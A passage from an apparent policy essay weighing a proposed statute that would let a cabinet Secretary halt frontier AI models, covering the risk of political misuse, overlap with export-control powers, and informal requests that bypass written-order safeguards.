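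The opposite worry is that officials will use any power they have. Justice Jackson's remark that emergency powers tend to kindle emergencies applies to a statute that lets one Secretary stop any frontier model. The July FRONTIER Act would extend this power to models still in development and, unless an order provided otherwise, to later models trained largely on a restricted model's answers. The new Under Secretary for AI Security would advise on the decision, but the Secretary could ignore the advice. Requiring the Under Secretary's agreement would add perhaps a day and make a purely political order harder to issue, although the Secretary would also appoint that official.

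This objection is weaker because officials already claim such a power under export control law, with fewer limits than a narrow statute would set. The statute could reduce the temptation if it replaced that power, but would increase it if it merely added another.

Officials could also avoid every safeguard on orders by making a request instead. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 without receiving an order, so it had no written reasons or expiry date. Stricter rules for orders might make such requests more common. The July FRONTIER Act might cover some of them, because it applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, but a company hoping for quick approval is unlikely to sue. Congress could instead require officials to put each request in writing and send a copy to the relevant committees within three days. This would keep Congress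 informed while still letting officials ask for a delay on the day they learned of a danger.
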